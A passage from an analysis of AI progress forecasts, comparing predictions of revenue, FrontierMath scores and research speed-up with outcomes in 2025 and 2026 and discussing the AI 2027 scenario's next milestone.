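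Superhuman coders have not arrived yet. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. For superhuman coders to arrive by March 2027, AI's help with research would have to increase by much more than METR has measured so far.

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd found that their six-month predictions usually came true in six to 18 months.

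Some forecasts have been much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

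Forecasts for 2025 alone were much more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but they underestimated progress on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points. We would expect the larger errors in 2026 if progress sped up after people made their predictions. But the two reviews cover different forecasters and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

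None of this shows that the brakes are weak, because test scores and revenue can rise quickly while research still depends on people and chips. A forecaster could have underestimated scores and revenue without being wrong about r. AI 2027's next milestone, a multiplier of 5 in March 2027, is a more direct test. By the same arithmetic as before, reaching it would mean that Anthropic's models were improving almost four times as fast as before October 2025.
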